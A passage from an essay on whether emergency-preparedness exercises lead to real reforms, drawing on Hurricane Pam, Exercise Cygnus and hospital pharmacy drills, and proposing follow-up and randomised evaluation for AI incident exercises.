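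The results are less encouraging for tabletops. Of the 28 respondents who attended Socrates, 24 said it had improved their ability to respond, compared with 5 of the 13 who attended Elsa. Three of those five had attended both. Prashanth and colleagues count the Manchester study as evidence about tabletop exercises, but the scenario they list for it comes from Socrates, which was not a tabletop. Nearly all AI exercises are discussions, so they are more like Elsa than Socrates.

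*Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers Asia, the Middle East and Africa, gives another reason for caution. Countries that had exercised together said that doing so improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic. But participants rated the exercises lowest for identifying important gaps, which is supposed to be one of the main reasons to hold them.

Cybersecurity would be a closer match for AI, but controlled studies of whether exercises help organisations in real attacks are hard to find. The studies of the simulated security centre and the AI-run card game both tested students, and neither followed an organisation through an attack.

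### Hurricane Pam and Exercise Cygnus

Two exercises on dangers other than AI closely resembled disasters that came later, and in both cases the government had time to act. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana spent five days working through Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that moved slowly over New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. In 2016, the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe flu pandemic, a little over three years before COVID-19.

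The Hurricane Pam exercise was meant to produce a plan. *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (Beriwal, 2006), written by the head of the company that ran it, describes it as a set of planning workshops. Louisiana had been seeking federal support for such a plan since 1999, but FEMA did not fund the work until 2004, and then cut the budget. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports how Senator Susan Collins described the consequences at a hearing. The states had wanted to simulate an evacuation from a storm that broke through the levees. With less money, they used a weaker storm and left out the evacuation. The organisers also postponed a follow-up session until July 2005, a month before Katrina, and nobody produced further planning documents in time.

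Michael Brown, FEMA's director at the time, gave the same explanation, telling the Associated Press that "money was not available to do the follow-up" (quoted in SourceWatch's *“Hurricane Pam” simulation*). But the government was paying for many other exercises. PBS (2006) reports that only two of more than 200 homeland security exercises in 2004 were about hurricanes, because the department was concentrating on terrorism.

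Some of the work was still useful. State and local officials told the Senate hearing that they had put ideas from Pam into practice and that this had reduced the harm. They had an interest in defending their preparations, but a House of Representatives report also found that the lessons had been partly carried out.

Britain's preparations were "not currently sufficient" for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic, according to the final report on Cygnus. The COVID-19 inquiry heard, according to Peters, in *Lloyd*, that the government then kept the lessons secret from local councils. Councils arrange care for elderly people and would have had to do much of the work in a pandemic, but they couldn't fix weaknesses they hadn't been told about.

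After Cygnus, too, the government carried out part of the work. Officials drafted emergency legislation that became the basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. As with Pam, other preparations slowed or stopped when people and money went to a danger that seemed more urgent. This time, civil servants moved to planning for a possible exit from the European Union without a deal.

Carrying out every lesson from Cygnus might still not have been enough, because the exercise was about flu. Hallett found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had thought too little about mass testing, contact tracing and isolating those infected. An organisation can therefore fail even if it learns exactly what an exercise taught, and this is a serious possibility for AI exercises too.

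### What keeps a recommendation alive

These cases suggest that making someone responsible for a recommendation, setting a deadline, providing money and holding a second exercise each help to get it carried out.

Responsibility was unclear in Britain, where Hallett describes the bodies in charge of emergency planning as "labyrinthine". She recommends that each of the UK's governments put a single committee of ministers in charge, led by the head of government or a deputy. On a much smaller scale, the Australian workplace kit makes somebody responsible for each action. Chambers and colleagues recommend debriefing with people who have the power to make the improvements. They also describe exercises in which participants began writing the improvement plan before they left, and others in which participants returned a few weeks later for a second debrief.

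CISA's playbook had a publication date, and the agency came close to meeting it. The COVID-19 inquiry wanted the British government to face similar deadlines, including one for an action plan within six months of a major exercise. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* describes a hesitant reply. Ministers said they would aim to publish the lessons within three months, unless they had a good reason not to, such as national security, but that a public report might take up to 12 months. The exception could let the government withhold an exercise's lessons again, as it did with Cygnus. A June 2025 progress update (UK Government, 2025) listed the recommendation for regular public reports on preparedness as closed, but not the recommendations to hold a regular pandemic exercise and to publish lessons.

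Pam shows most clearly what happens without money. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* also lists lack of staff and funds among the barriers to holding exercises, along with weak coordination and rigid hierarchies. An organiser could set aside part of the budget for the six months afterwards. With a $50,000 budget, for example, spending $30,000 on the exercise and $20,000 on fixing the problems it reveals will probably do more good than spending all $50,000 on an exercise with better videos.

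A second exercise shows whether an organisation fixed the problems found in the first. *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* reports on four Swiss hospital pharmacies that each held two full-scale exercises at least four months apart. In the first, staff carried out 69 per cent of the actions that assessors expected. Afterwards, three pharmacies wrote their first disaster plans and the fourth improved its existing one. In the second exercise, staff carried out 84 per cent of the expected actions, and the time needed to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. Part of the improvement may have come from staff getting used to being tested, but assembling a team faster could still help in a real disaster.

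Following up on an AI exercise could be quite simple. Suppose a county discovers that nobody on the night shift knows how to switch off the AI that answers emergency calls. The county could make the head of the call centre responsible for getting the supplier's emergency number by 31 March, pay for the supplier's night-time support, and test the number in April.

The evidence for these four conditions comes from a handful of cases, and it is easy to find reasons for a failure once it has happened. Organisations that name an owner and pay for repairs probably also care more about the problem, which could explain much of their success.

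### Whether the exercise caused the change

Even when a reform follows an exercise, the organisation might have made it anyway. Five days after the first exercise, for example, WaterISAC was already describing CISA's playbook as a project due by the end of the year and the exercise as support for it. The exercises may have improved the text, but the one in Virginia was not why CISA decided to write it. The Manchester plan was also in development before Elsa and Socrates, although the interviews suggest that those exercises gave managers the confidence to use it.

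Sometimes the same worry leads to both the exercise and the reform. After a near miss, a hospital may book a tabletop exercise and hire an emergency planner in the same month, when it would have hired the planner anyway. In other cases, a real event happens between the exercise and the reform. An AI company that held a drill in June 2026 and tightened its security in August might have been responding to the drill or to the July break-in at Hugging Face.

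An organiser with enough volunteers could separate these causes, which a before-and-after comparison can't do. Suppose 80 small organisations ask for a one-hour chatbot exercise like the Australian one. She could choose 40 at random to play in March, ask the rest to wait until October, and collect the current emergency plans of all 80 in September. If 20 organisations in the first group and 8 in the second had improved their plans, the exercise would have caused about 12 of the first group's 20 improvements. A study of this size would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference.

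She could also measure performance without waiting for a disaster. With the owners' permission, someone who didn't know which organisations had played could phone each one at nine in the evening, report an invented fault in its chatbot, and time how long it took to reach a person who could switch it off. If the organisations that had played had better plans but were no faster than the others, the exercise would have improved their plans but not their response.
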